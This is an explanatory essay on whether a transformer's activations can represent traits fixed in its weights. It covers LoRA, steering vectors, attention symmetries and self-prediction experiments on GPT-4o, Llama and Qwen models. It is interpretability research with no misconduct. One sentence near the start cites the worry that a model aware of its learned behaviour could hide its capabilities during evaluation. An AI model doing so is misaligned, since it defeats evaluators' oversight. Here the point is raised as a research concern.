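# Whether a Transformer's Activations Can Represent Properties Stored in Its Weights

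## Weights, activations and what a model can say about itself

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next piece of it. The model's weights, also called parameters and written θ, are the numbers that training sets. A modern model has billions of them, and they determine how the network transforms any input. Its activations are the numbers it computes while processing a particular input, so they change with the input while the weights stay the same.

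A model's traits depend on its weights. A trait is a lasting tendency across many inputs, such as preferring risky options, flattering users or writing insecure code. A model's outputs, including its descriptions of its traits, come from its activations. If someone asks a model whether it likes risk, its reply is a trait report. Whether that report has any connection with the trait matters in practice. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) describes an auditor who wants to use a model's stated attitude to risk to predict how it will act when giving financial advice. In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) worry about the opposite case, in which a model that can describe its own learned behaviour uses that ability to hide its capabilities during an evaluation.

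### One forward pass

A forward pass is one run of the network, from input text to probabilities for the next token. Tokens are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. The network's embedding matrix has one row for each token in the vocabulary, and each row is a vector, a list of *d* numbers. The network first replaces each token in the input with its row. In GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model from 2020, *d* is 12,288.

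From then on the network keeps one running vector for each token, and every layer adds something to it. Interpretability researchers call this vector the residual stream, and their picture of it comes largely from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Nearly all current language models are transformers, and a transformer layer has two parts.

Attention comes first, and it moves information between positions. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes it one attention head at a time. At position *i*, the head multiplies the current vector xᵢ by a query matrix to get a query, and multiplies every vector xⱼ at that position or earlier by a key matrix to get a key. It takes the dot product of the query with each key, rescales the results, and applies the softmax function,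 which turns any list of numbers into positive fractions that sum to one. Each fraction aᵢⱼ sets how much position *i* takes from position *j*. The head then multiplies each xⱼ by a value matrix and an output matrix, and adds up the results in those proportions. Several heads do this in parallel, and the layer adds their outputs to xᵢ.

The other part is the multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, which works on each position separately:

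MLP(x) = W₂ σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

The matrix W₁ usually turns the vector into a much longer list of numbers. A simple nonlinear function, σ, then acts on each number separately (in the original transformer, it sets negative numbers to zero), and W₂ reduces the result to *d* numbers, which also go into the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, describes attention as mainly routing and combining information across positions, and MLPs as often transforming features and retrieving facts.

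*Thinking Outside the Box* (2026) fits the whole computation into three lines. The first two repeat for every layer, and the third comes once, at the end:

x̃ᵢ = xᵢ + Attn(x₁, …, xᵢ)

xᵢ (for the next layer) = x̃ᵢ + MLP(x̃ᵢ)

p(next token) = softmax(Unembed(xᵢ))

Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so the last vector equals the original embedding plus the contributions of all the attention and MLP blocks. Unembedding multiplies this vector by one last weight matrix to give a score for each token in the vocabulary. To write a sentence, the software converts the scores to probabilities, samples a token from them, appends it to the text and runs the network again with the same weights.

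| Step | Weights: the same for every input | Activations: new for every input |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | embedding matrix | one vector per token |
| Attention | query, key, value and output matrices | queries, keys, values, the fractions aᵢⱼ |
| MLP | W₁, W₂, b₁, b₂ | the values after σ, the block's output |
| Prediction | unembedding matrix | scores and probabilities |

Researchers often call the fractions aᵢⱼ "attention weights", but they depend on the input and so belong with the activations. Some recent models, including DeepSeek-V3, use a mixture-of-experts design, in which the choice of MLPs that process each token depends on the input, but the numbers stored in each MLP stay the same.

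### Fine-tuning, LoRA and steering vectors

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a narrower set of examples, each a prompt with a desired completion. It repeatedly adjusts the weights to make each completion more probable given its prompt, which changes them from θ₀ to θ₀ + Δθ. If the prompts are gambles and the completions are always the riskier choice, training rewards the model only for making those choices, not for describing them.

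Full fine-tuning changes every weight, so Δθ is as large as the model. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper way, low-rank adaptation, which most of the experiments on trait reports now use. It leaves the original matrix W₀ frozen and trains a small addition to it, the product of two thin matrices:

h = W₀x + BAx

If W₀ has *d* rows and *k* columns, then B is *d* by *r* and A is *r* by *k*, where the rank *r* is a small number. B starts at zero, so the adapted model initially behaves exactly like the original. In practice, a constant also scales the BA term. A square matrix of GPT-3's width has about 151 million entries, while a rank-1 adapter for it has 24,576. Hu and colleagues used rank-4 adapters on only the query and value matrices, which reduced the storage for each fine-tuned version of GPT-3 from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

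After training, an engineer can add BA to W₀ and keep only the sum, W = W₀ + BA. W alone doesn't show which part of it came from fine-tuning. Someone who still has W₀ can recover BA by subtracting W₀ from W, but the network uses only W in an ordinary run.

A steering vector changes behaviour without changing any weights. It is a fixed vector *v*, which a researcher adds to the activations at some layer during the forward pass:

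h̃ = h + αv

where α sets the strength. One common recipe starts from two sets of prompts, for instance requests that a model refuses and matched requests that it grants. The researcher averages the activations over each set and subtracts one average from the other. Adding the resulting direction makes refusal more likely, and removing it makes refusal less likely. Barez and colleagues treat success of this kind as evidence that the direction influences the behaviour, and they warn against reading more into it. The added vector may disturb several things at once, and a direction that works on one set of inputs may fail on another.

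A rank-1 LoRA adapter acts much like steering. B is a single column *b* and A a single row *a*, so the adapter adds *b* multiplied by the number *a*·x to the output. The input changes the amount added but not the direction. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026), a study of a different family of transformers, describes a rank-1 adapter as a steering vector with an input-dependent weight. A permanent change to the weights can therefore appear in the activations as a push in one direction, with a strength that depends on the input.

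### Activations, policy and weights as things to report on

A model's statement about itself could concern its activations at that moment, its behavior, or its weights. Discussions of "introspection" in language models often fail to distinguish these. *Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav et al., 2026) gives definitions that do.

Naphade and colleagues start from the model's policy, π(a|s), which maps a state *s* to probabilities over actions *a*. For a language model, the state is the text so far and the action is the next word. Let *f* be a question about the policy, such as "what will the second word of the answer to this prompt be?" A model has policy introspection with respect to *f* if it can compute f(π(a|s), s) directly and with high accuracy. "Directly" means without writing the answer first and then looking at it, so they forbid the model to reason in text before it replies. They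 also count questions about the long run, such as which side the model will take after thinking a dilemma through, and questions about which prompt probably produced a given output.

Mechanistic introspection is broader because the question may also involve the model's parameters, as in f(θ, π(a|s), s). One form, activation introspection, is the ability to monitor internal processing rather than the output, for example to tell which internal circuit is active. The paper's human parallel is the "feeling of knowing", such as being sure you know an actor's name but being unable to recall it. Another form, weight introspection, is the ability to reason about how the parameters shape computation regardless of the current state, for example to predict which small changes would disrupt it. The human parallel for this is the thought "I am bad at names".

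That last example is looser than the definition it illustrates. People learn that they are bad at names by forgetting names or hearing complaints about it, so they are generalising from their behaviour on many occasions and need to know nothing about their own neurons. The formal definitions do draw a real distinction, though. Weights fix the policy, so every fact about the policy is in a sense a fact about the weights, but some facts about the weights are not facts about the policy, because different weights can give the same policy. For example, if every entry of B in a LoRA adapter is doubled and every entry of A is halved, the product BA and all the model's outputs stay the same, so one could not distinguish the two versions using even a complete description of the model's behaviour.

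Grace Kind (2025), in *Architectural Introspection, Hardware Introspection*, classifies introspection differently. Behavioural introspection covers a model's predictions of its own future or hypothetical outputs, and stateful introspection covers reports on its activations. Kind adds architectural questions (how many layers do you have?) and hardware questions (are you running on a GPU?), and finds it hard to imagine how a model would acquire the ability to answer the hardware ones. The scheme has no separate category for individual weights. Kind's central example is a model that tends to write insecure code and can say so, with no hint in its context and no training to say it. A trait report is interesting only under those two conditions, because a model that has seen the answer in its prompt or been trained to give it shows only that it can repeat it.

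On either scheme, a trait report describes behaviour. "I prefer risky options" is a claim about the model's policy over a great many states, most of them nothing like the conversation in which the question comes up.

### The model that likes risk

Betley and colleagues devised an experiment in 2025 that illustrates this difficulty, and several groups have since used it. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, ran it on Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight model from Google. Each training example presents an invented scenario with two options, such as 50 dollars for certain or a 50% chance of 150 dollars. One model is trained to always choose the risky option, and a comparison model is trained to always choose the safe one. The training data never labels the options as risky or safe.

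After fine-tuning the smaller Gemma 2 9B on the same kind of gamble, Bozoukov and colleagues asked it questions such as "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" and required a one-word reply. They also asked for a number from 0 (completely risk-averse) to 100 (completely risk-seeking). In another question, they told the model that it had been fine-tuned to choose between lotteries in a particular way, but not which way.

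The model will always answer, because the softmax gives every token some probability on every prompt, and a guess between two words will be right half the time. A model might also answer from what its original training text contains about AI systems in general. Risk is also an unpromising subject for accurate self-report. According to *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, it is the disposition on which earlier tests most consistently failed to link what models say with what they do. Humans are not much better. In a large 2017 study, people's answers on different risk questionnaires agreed with one another, but their choices in behavioural tasks correlated only weakly with those answers and with their choices in other tasks.

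Models fine-tuned on risky gambles tend to call themselves risk-seeking. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) holds that this result requires privileged access, meaning that a model can learn something about its own internals more reliably or with less effort than an outside observer could. The result does not seem to establish this, because an outsider can discover the same preference by offering the model a few dozen gambles and counting the risky choices, and a correct answer alone does not show how the model reached it.

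When the copy trained on risky options and the copy trained on safe ones are asked the same question, both receive the same tokens and look up the same embeddings. Wang and colleagues attached their adapters only to MLP blocks, so the two computations are identical until the first adapted MLP. If one copy then says "risk" and the other "safety", the difference must have entered where the altered matrices multiplied the vectors passing through. In that sense the answer comes from the weights. But the weights only act on the vectors and are not among them, and the preference itself shows up in the policy on inputs that contain gambles, which this question does not.

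Information stored in the weights could still reach the activations in several ways. The network might compute what it would choose if offered a gamble, and answer accordingly. Fine-tuning might have changed a self-description that the model can recall the way it recalls a country's capital. The adapter might push the residual stream in the same direction on every prompt, including this one, and later layers might turn that push into the word "risk". A researcher could also include the weights themselves in the prompt.

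## Why a forward pass never reads its own weights

The weights take part in every step of a forward pass, yet no step passes them to the next one as data. From this fact one can build an argument that a model's traits cannot appear in its activations at all:

1. A layer receives activations and nothing else: the residual-stream vectors at its own position and, for attention, at earlier positions.
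2. Weights enter as the multiplier, never as the thing multiplied. A layer with weights W that receives x passes on Wx, and W itself stays behind.
3. An earlier weight can therefore affect a later layer only through what it did to this input.
4. A trait is a property of the weights that shows up across many inputs, most of them absent from the conversation.
5. So no activation can contain information about a trait, and a trait report has nothing to go on.

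The first three steps describe the architecture and are nearly right. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) draws a comparison with reflection, a feature of some programming languages. An ordinary program uses the values in its memory, while a reflective program can also obtain a description of those values and act on it. The paper leaves open whether transformers represent their activations in this second way. The question is simpler for weights, because the architecture has no operation that returns a description of a matrix. Weight introspection needs θ as an input, which a forward pass does not accept. Naphade and colleagues left tests of this ability to future work.

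A reader raised a shorter version of the argument in a comment on *Introspection in LLMs*, a LessWrong post, asking whether introspection is impossible because transformers are purely feed-forward. The author had expected it to be impossible when starting the research, but some positive results prompted a search for mechanisms. One idea was that post-training, in which a model evaluates its own outputs, leads its later middle layers to represent its confidence. The feed-forward design is probably irrelevant, because a recurrent network, which feeds its activations back into itself, would also multiply them by its weights without ever receiving those weights as input.

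The argument goes wrong at step 5. Under step 3, a weight can affect later layers through this input, but step 5 assumes it has no effect.

### What one input reveals about a matrix

A matrix with four entries is enough to show how much gets through. Take

W = [[2, 0], [1, 3]] and x = (1, 0)

Wx = (2·1 + 0·0, 1·1 + 3·0) = (2, 1)

The output is exactly the first column of W, so a weight can appear among the activations if the input selects it. The embedding step works this way. Looking up a token's row is the same as multiplying the embedding matrix by a vector with a 1 in that token's place and zeros elsewhere, and the result is a piece of θ in the residual stream.

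The second column of W leaves no mark on this output. Replace it with other numbers, to get W' = [[2, 5], [1, −4]], and compare the two matrices on three inputs:

| Input x | Wx | W'x |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (2, 1) | (2, 1) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 3) | (5, −4) |
| (1, 1) | (2, 4) | (7, −3) |

No number of later layers can distinguish W from W' using the output for (1, 0). For either of the other inputs, the sign of the output's second number is enough to distinguish them.

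The change from W to W' is a rank-1 LoRA adapter, the product of the column *b* = (5, −7) and the row *a* = (0, 1). It adds *b*(*a*·x) to Wx, and this term is zero for x = (1, 0). Suppose fine-tuning had produced this adapter and it were the whole basis of a trait. An input with no component along *a* would then give the same activations with or without the trait. The question "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" could be such an input if the adapter responds only to gambles.

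*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025), a survey of weight changes that leave a network's outputs unchanged, calls such cases data-dependent symmetries. A data-dependent symmetry is a family of weight changes that preserves the output on a given set of inputs, but not necessarily on others. Here the family consists of every possible change to the second column.

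An MLP similarly multiplies each column of W₂ by one entry of σ(W₁x + b₁) and outputs the sum. Where σ sets an entry to zero, the matching column contributes nothing, so any changes fine-tuning made to that column don't affect the residual stream on that input.

In a large model, an adapter will usually add something to the output even on an unrelated prompt. Two random directions in a 5,120-dimensional space typically have a cosine of about 0.014, and many current models use smooth versions of σ that rarely give exactly zero. The size of the adapter's contribution can't be determined from the algebra alone, so it may or may not be large enough to matter, because the vectors in a trained network are far from random.

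Even an input that involves every column does not determine W. The output (2, 4) for x = (1, 1) also fits the matrix [[1, 1], [2, 2]], because two equations cannot fix four unknowns. A longer prompt exposes more of W, since the same matrix multiplies the vector at every position, and two linearly independent inputs with their outputs would determine all four entries. But a later layer receives the old vector and the new contribution already added together, and pretraining rewards predicting text, not solving for W.

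### A difference that no input reveals

Some differences between weights stay out of reach on every prompt. The adapter with B doubled and A halved was one, and attention heads have a richer version. At position *i*, a head adds this to the residual stream:

W_O Σⱼ aᵢⱼ W_V xⱼ

Here W_V is the value matrix and W_O the output matrix. Choose any invertible matrix M of the right size, and replace W_V by M·W_V and W_O by W_O·M⁻¹. The head now adds

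W_O M⁻¹ Σⱼ aᵢⱼ M W_V xⱼ = W_O Σⱼ aᵢⱼ W_V xⱼ

The fractions aᵢⱼ stay the same because they depend only on queries and keys. M is the same for every position, so it factors out of the sum and cancels against M⁻¹. For example, if M makes each value vector ten times as long, the new output matrix divides the result by ten. A researcher who recorded the head's value vectors would see the difference, but the rest of the network receives only what the head adds to the residual stream, which is unchanged on every input.

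Separately trained networks can differ in this way even where they do the same thing, so Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, use the swap to line up two models before averaging their weights. In many recent models, several heads share one set of keys and values. For these models, *Neural Compression over Equivalence Classes* (2026) describes a version of the swap in which one M alters the shared value matrix and its inverse alters the output matrix of every head that uses it. The paper also notes that the swap is exact in algebra, but that rounding the new matrices to the precision of the stored weights can slightly change the result.

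In *Same Function, Different Gradients*, Kim (2026) made changes of this kind to trained models, including GPT-2 models and a Llama-style model with 1.1 billion parameters, and confirmed that their predictions stayed the same. The change to value vectors works with any method of encoding token positions. For queries and keys, some of those methods rule out a general M, but multiplying a head's queries by a number and dividing its keys by the same number still works.

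Such differences can still have consequences. Engineers often decide which attention heads to delete from a model by looking at gradients, which measure how much the training loss would change if a weight changed slightly. Kim rescaled the queries and keys of an ELECTRA language model fine-tuned to classify the sentiment of sentences. The original and rescaled versions made identical predictions, but their gradients ranked the heads differently. The same deletion rule therefore removed 22 heads from each version, four of them different, and the trimmed models scored 50.92% and 94.84%. The original model's output could not have shown which version it was, because no forward pass distinguishes the two.

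For the standard attention formula, *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers* (Tran, Vo and colleagues, 2024) gives a nearly complete account of which weight differences are beyond reach in this way. It proves that two sets of attention weights compute the same function on all inputs if and only if one can be turned into the other by reordering the heads, applying swaps of the M kind to values and outputs, and applying the matching swaps to queries and keys. The theorem requires that certain products of the matrices have full rank and that no two heads share the same query-key product. Almost any random initialization meets these conditions. A head in GPT-3 has value vectors of length 128, so M has 16,384 free entries, while the head's value and output matrices together have about 3.1 million. By this count, the swap hides about half a percent of what those two matrices contain.

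The two versions behave identically on every input, so they have the same traits, including any preferences. The example shows that a model can't report its exact weights, but it doesn't rule out that the model could report its attitude to risk.

In some simpler networks, behaviour on all inputs determines almost everything about the weights. According to Zhao and colleagues, mathematicians have shown that, under known conditions, two tanh networks that compute the same function must have the same weights, apart from the order of the neurons and some flipped signs. The main obstacle to a trait report is therefore that one forward pass supplies so few inputs.

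### Weights that enter as data

Biases are also exceptions to step 2 of the argument. The bias b₂ in the MLP formula is a list of weights that the block adds to every token's vector, whatever the input is. Fine-tuning that changed only b₂ would amount to adding a steering vector of constant strength throughout every conversation. Biases have become less common, and Ferrando and colleagues list Llama, PaLM and OLMo among the models that leave them out.

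Prefix tuning, as *ReasonCACHE* (2026) describes it, freezes all the pretrained weights and trains extra key and value vectors at each layer. Every query attends to these vectors, which are parameters, alongside the keys and values computed from real tokens.

Even a model without biases or trained prefixes has activations that depend on the weights alone. Many models place the same special token at the start of every text. Under causal masking, the rule that a position can attend only to itself and to earlier positions, the first token has nothing to attend to but itself. Its attention fraction a₁₁ is therefore always 1, and its vector goes through each layer as follows:

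x̃₁ = x₁ + W_O W_V x₁ (summed over the heads)

x₁ (for the next layer) = x̃₁ + MLP(x̃₁)

The initial x₁ is a row of the embedding matrix, and each layer computes the next x₁ from the previous one using more weights. The user's words aren't used in this computation, so a different prompt cannot alter the vector at any layer. Fine-tuning can alter it because it changes the weights.

Later tokens do use the first position. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) measures, from 0 to 1, how strongly attention concentrates on a given position. The first position scored 0.93 in Llama 2 7B and 0.99 in Llama 3.2 3B, while the sixteenth position in Llama 2 scored 0.0001. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025), removing the start token from a model always trained with one raised its loss from 2.69 to 7.56, so it predicted text much worse.

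That dependence might have little to do with what the vector contains. The same work holds that heads attend to the first token to avoid mixing the other tokens together too much, which would make the position mainly a place to put spare attention. *BOS Summary* (Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the contents matter at least somewhat. The researchers thought it wasteful for every later token to read a vector that doesn't depend on the input, so they let the start token attend to the whole prompt at a single layer. Average accuracy on four tests with images and text rose by 1.2 to 1.7 percentage points in each of four models, compared with the same step-by-step prompting without the change. Later layers can thus make some use of what they find there, but the experiment did not address whether they ever find anything about a trait.

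For any fixed opening, the activations at its tokens depend only on the weights, because, as *Lexico* (2024) states, the keys and values of earlier tokens do not depend on later ones. *PrefixBench-H100* (2026) explains that vLLM, a program for running language models, can therefore store the keys and values for an opening that many requests share, such as a company's standard instructions, and reuse them for each new request. An operator who fine-tunes the model has to discard the stored copies, since the new weights would generally produce different keys and values.

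So activations reflect more than the current input. But a fixed opening is still only one input, and the matrix example fully applies to it. If the start token's vector has no component along the directions an adapter responds to, the adapter will not change it.

### Room for a copy and room for a bit

A different objection to trait reports appeals to size: a model is far too big to fit inside its own activations. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, ran their experiments on OLMo 3 32B, an open model with about 32 billion parameters. It has 64 layers and a residual stream of width 5,120, so one token has

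64 × 5,120 = 327,680

numbers in its residual stream over the whole pass. The model has roughly 98,000 parameters for each of them.

One token's residual stream is too small to hold a full copy of the weights. If each number takes 16 bits, the weights have 2^(16 × 32 billion) possible settings, while the residual stream has only 2^(16 × 327,680) possible states. Many different settings must therefore produce the same state, so no procedure could recover the weights from the state alone. A prompt of about 98,000 tokens would have roughly as many possible states as the weights have settings, but its activations would not necessarily contain a copy of the weights, and they would also have to represent the meaning of the text.

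A trait needs much less room. One bit can record whether a model prefers risk or safety. Bozoukov and colleagues asked their models to rate themselves with a whole number from 0 to 100, which takes fewer than seven bits, so a single 16-bit activation could hold two such answers. A good deal of fine-tuning would fit too. A rank-1 adapter for a square matrix of width 5,120 has 10,240 entries, so one token's residual stream could hold 32 such adapters.

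Less information can pass from activations to words, but still enough for a model to report a simple preference. Only the last layer's 5,120 numbers go into the prediction, and one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can convey at most about 17 bits. A one-word answer to "risk or safety?" needs only one bit. The size objection therefore applies to a model reciting its weights, but not to one saying that it likes to gamble.

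### Information across a population of models

Activations can have room for a fact about the weights without containing it. To contain information about a property of the weights, they must narrow down what that property might be. In one fixed model the weights are constant, so there is nothing to narrow down. A decoder that ignores the activations and always prints "risk-seeking" would be right every time about a risk-seeking model.

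The question makes sense only for a population of models that differ in the trait. Let T(θ) be the trait of the model with weights θ, for example 1 if it prefers risk and 0 if it prefers safety, and let h(θ, x) be its activations on a prompt x that every model receives. The activations carry information about the trait on that prompt if they narrow down which value of T(θ) a model has. In practice, we can test this by checking whether one fixed decoder recovers T(θ) from h(θ, x) across the population more often than the best guess that ignores the activations. That guess is right half the time if the population is divided evenly between risk and safety.

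If half the models in a population use W and half use W', and the trait is which of the two a model has, no decoder can do better than 50% on the prompt (1, 0). On (1, 1), the rule "answer W' if the second number is negative" is always right. So whether activations carry information about a trait depends on the prompt. If the models differ only in the choice of M inside an attention head, a decoder that reads the residual stream will fail on every prompt. The start token's vector is the same for every text, so it carries no information about the user's text, but it can differ between models and so may carry information about a trait.

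The same decoder has to work for all the models. If each model had its own, a decoder could pass by always printing the same answer, the correct one for its model. The decoder also has to succeed on models that weren't used to fit it. A linear decoder that reads one layer of OLMo 3 32B has 5,120 coefficients, enough to almost always sort forty models into any two groups, even random ones, so a perfect score on the forty models used to fit it isn't evidence that their activations represent the property.

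The models also need a common coordinate system. Li and Shen describe a change that rotates the entire residual stream. Every matrix that writes to the stream applies the rotation and every matrix that reads from it undoes it, so all the vectors in the stream change but the model's outputs stay the same. (The change requires a particular form of normalisation before each block, and engineers can convert standard models to that form exactly.) A decoder fitted to the original model could fail completely on the rotated copy, even though the two models have identical traits. Models trained from different random starting points may differ in a similar way. A set of copies fine-tuned from one base model is safer to test, and researchers have run tests of this kind on such sets.

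A decoder trained on a population of models can also pick up the wrong property. If all the risk-seeking copies also trained for longer, or on longer texts, the decoder might detect that difference instead of the attitude to risk. Avoiding this means varying training time and text length independently of the trait, which takes many models. Large collections exist, at least for small transformers. Tran and colleagues released more than 125,000 checkpoints, but the decoder they trained on them reads weights, not activations.

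Even when a decoder convincingly recovers information from a model's activations, the model may not be able to report it. Rubin and colleagues measured this gap within single models, using a temporary disturbance rather than a trait. They gave OLMo 3 32B nine numbered sentences, added a vector to its activations on one of them, and asked the model which one. They also fitted a linear decoder to the activations at the position where the model answers. Early in pretraining, after 8.4 billion tokens, the decoder found the right sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were at chance, 11.1%. In the finished base model, the decoder scored 99.1% and the model 89.6%. Passing vectors from layer to layer can leave a recoverable trace even without training. With the weights still at their random starting values, the decoder scored 37.2%, against 11.3% when Rubin and colleagues shuffled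 the labels.

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) found a similar gap in eight models from seven families. When asked whether something had altered their internal computation, none of the models did better than chance, while a linear decoder detected the alterations with 75% to 95.8% accuracy. A model fine-tuned to report such alterations did so almost perfectly, even for directions absent from its training. The activations already contained the information before fine-tuning, which taught the model to use it in its answers.

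## Answering by self-simulation

Whoever asks a model about a trait chooses the input that its weights act on. An adapter that responds only to gambles has no effect on the activations when the question is "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?", but it does affect them when the question contains a gamble, such as "Suppose someone offered you 50 dollars for certain or a 50% chance of 150 dollars. Would you take the chance?"

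A model could then answer by self-simulation, which means computing what it would do and reading off the result. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025) suggested this mechanism in *Looking Inward* and ran the experiments that much of the later work responds to.

### The second letter of the next country

One of their training questions makes a good example. A model that receives the prompt "What is the next country? Laos, Peru, Fiji" replies "Togo". The hypothetical version quotes this prompt and asks what the second character of the response would be. The right answer is "o", and the model has to give it immediately, without writing "Togo" first. If the network simulates itself, the computation goes roughly like this:

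1. The quoted prompt enters the network as ordinary tokens, and the layers process it with the same weights that would process it in a real conversation.
2. Somewhere in the middle layers, the residual stream comes to represent the likely answer, Togo. The word appears nowhere in the text.
3. Attention carries this intermediate result to the last position, where the network has to predict its reply.
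4. Later layers extract the property that the question asks for. Tokens don't show their spelling, so the network must have learned that the second letter of "Togo" is "o".
5. The unembedding gives "o" a high score.

Binder and colleagues illustrate self-simulation with the phrase "Near the summits of Mount", where "Fuji" forms at one layer and its second letter, "u", forms some layers later. They call this account speculation, and their experiments measured only the models' outputs.

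Self-simulation yields a fact about the network's behaviour on one prompt. Any other weights that would produce "Togo" lead to the same "o", however different they are in other respects. The simulation can also be wrong, because the words before the quoted prompt alter the activations that follow. A model might simulate "Chad" and then output "Togo" in a real conversation.

Self-simulation can be tested for by training the model further so that it names a different country. The simulated answer should then change too, because it comes from the same weights, whereas a memorised self-description could stay the same.

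### Tests on GPT-4o and Llama

Binder and colleagues recorded a model's answers to many prompts, always taking the most probable token. They then fine-tuned the model on about 30,000 hypothetical questions about those answers, such as whether a number would be even or whether a choice would be the wealth-seeking one. They asked about properties of the answers because a model could reproduce an answer itself by ignoring the words "suppose you were asked". They used six sets of prompts for training and six others for testing.

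Before this training, the models did about as well as a guesser who always gives the most common answer. Training raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the new sets from 32.6% to 49.4%. To find out whether the models had only learned patterns from the examples, the researchers trained a second model on the same questions and answers about the first:

| Model whose answers are the target | Predicting itself | Prediction by another model |
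|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |
| GPT-4 | 48.6% | 34.9% (GPT-4o) |

GPT-4o is more capable than Llama, but it predicted Llama's behavior less accurately than Llama itself did. More data didn't close the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples. GPT-3.5's advantage in predicting itself was only 0.8 percentage points.

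The trained models also learned roughly how their probability was spread across possible answers, although their training examples showed only the most probable one. Suppose a model continues a list of animals with "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. The second letter is then "a" 70% of the time and "e" 30%, but the training data would contain only the "a" from "cat". Llama's predictions of these distributions were off by 8.7 points on average, compared with 23.0 before training and 21.3 for GPT-4o's predictions about Llama. This is consistent with a network that computes its probabilities for the next word and then derives the letter from them.

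In the most direct test, the researchers took the GPT-4o model they had trained to predict itself and changed its behaviour by fine-tuning it on 1,000 ordinary answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The new training data included no hypothetical questions. On new prompts where the fine-tuning had changed its behaviour, the model predicted its new answers with 35.4% accuracy and its old ones with 21.7%. On questions about which ethical stance it would take, each prediction had to match either the old or the new behaviour, and 76% matched the new. If the model had relied on a memorised list of its old answers, its predictions would have matched the old behaviour more often.

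Models could not predict properties that depended on a long output, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write, the number of words in a response, or whether "Are you sure?" would make them change their answers. Writing a story takes hundreds of forward passes, and each one depends on the words produced by the earlier ones, but a hypothetical question about the story allows only one pass before the answer. The training also did not consistently help on other tests of self-knowledge, such as coordinating with a copy of the same model.

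### Signs of a shared computation

*Introspective Coupling* (Guo, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence that a model's self-report reuses the computation behind the behaviour it describes. The researchers inserted hints into multiple-choice questions and trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to say how its answer would change without the hint. All the training examples described the original model. The model's behaviour drifted a little during training, despite a penalty for departing from its original answers. Where the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the model described the new behaviour 79% of the time. Without the penalty, its behaviour drifted further and its explanations fitted the original model better.

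Guo and colleagues then took two questions with the same hint, copied activations from one run into the other, one layer and token at a time, and measured how much each copy changed the model's answer and its explanation. The two effects had a correlation of 0.89 across all these positions. Some correlation is unsurprising because the model reads the same question when it answers and when it explains, but the correlation was only 0.527 in the model trained without the penalty. Training with the penalty seems to have made the explanation depend on much of the processing that produces the answer.

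### Does a model predict itself better than others can?

It is less clear whether this gives a model an advantage over an outsider. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested 21 open models, with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters, without special training. They gave each model pairs of nearly identical sentences, one grammatical and one not, and calculated how much more probability it assigned to the first sentence than to the second. They also asked it questions such as "Which sentence is a better English sentence?" If a model uses its own probabilities to answer, its answers should follow those probabilities more closely than another model's.

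Song and colleagues found that a model's answers matched the probabilities of a copy trained from a different random start about as well as they matched its own. The correlation between a model's answers and its own probabilities never exceeded 0.25. A second experiment, in which models chose between two possible next words, gave the same result, even on random strings of words with no correct continuation. Song and colleagues suspect that Binder and colleagues found an advantage for self-prediction partly because the models they paired were so different. Llama could predict its own behavior better than GPT-4o can simply because GPT-4o is less similar to it.

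The criticism is fair, but this null result is weak evidence about self-simulation. A model can tell which sentence is better English from what it has learned about grammar, without simulating itself. The models also had no training in self-prediction, and Binder and colleagues found hardly any ability to self-predict without such training.

Naphade and colleagues did find an advantage without training. Their test, Introspect-Bench, has 796 items in four tasks. Three tasks use questions about a model's policy, such as which side of an ethical dilemma it will take after reasoning. In the fourth, a model guesses a secret word from clues it wrote. Models scored higher on their own behaviour than other models did on average (p = 0.021, so a gap at least this large would arise about 2% of the time if there were no real advantage). But that average includes weak and dissimilar models, so a model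 could beat it and still do no better than the model most similar to it. Unlike Song and colleagues, Naphade and colleagues did not control for similarity.

Predicting a decision on the ethical dilemmas seems to require simulating a long output. When GPT 5.2 predicted what it would decide after reasoning, its prediction was much closer to its eventual decision than its immediate choice was. But it may have considered the dilemma more carefully without simulating the reasoning. In Qwen3-32B, the request for a prediction made one late layer spread its attention over more of the dilemma, and this accounted for 23.9% of the change in the model's preference.

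Other comparisons also disagree. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reports that trained models explain themselves better than other models explain them, even when the other models are more capable. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) finds that a model's explanations of its own behaviour help predict that behaviour more than explanations from models of other families do. But in *Would this change your answer?* (2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict how edits to a prompt would change a model's behaviour, and each model learned to predict the other as accurately as the other predicted itself.

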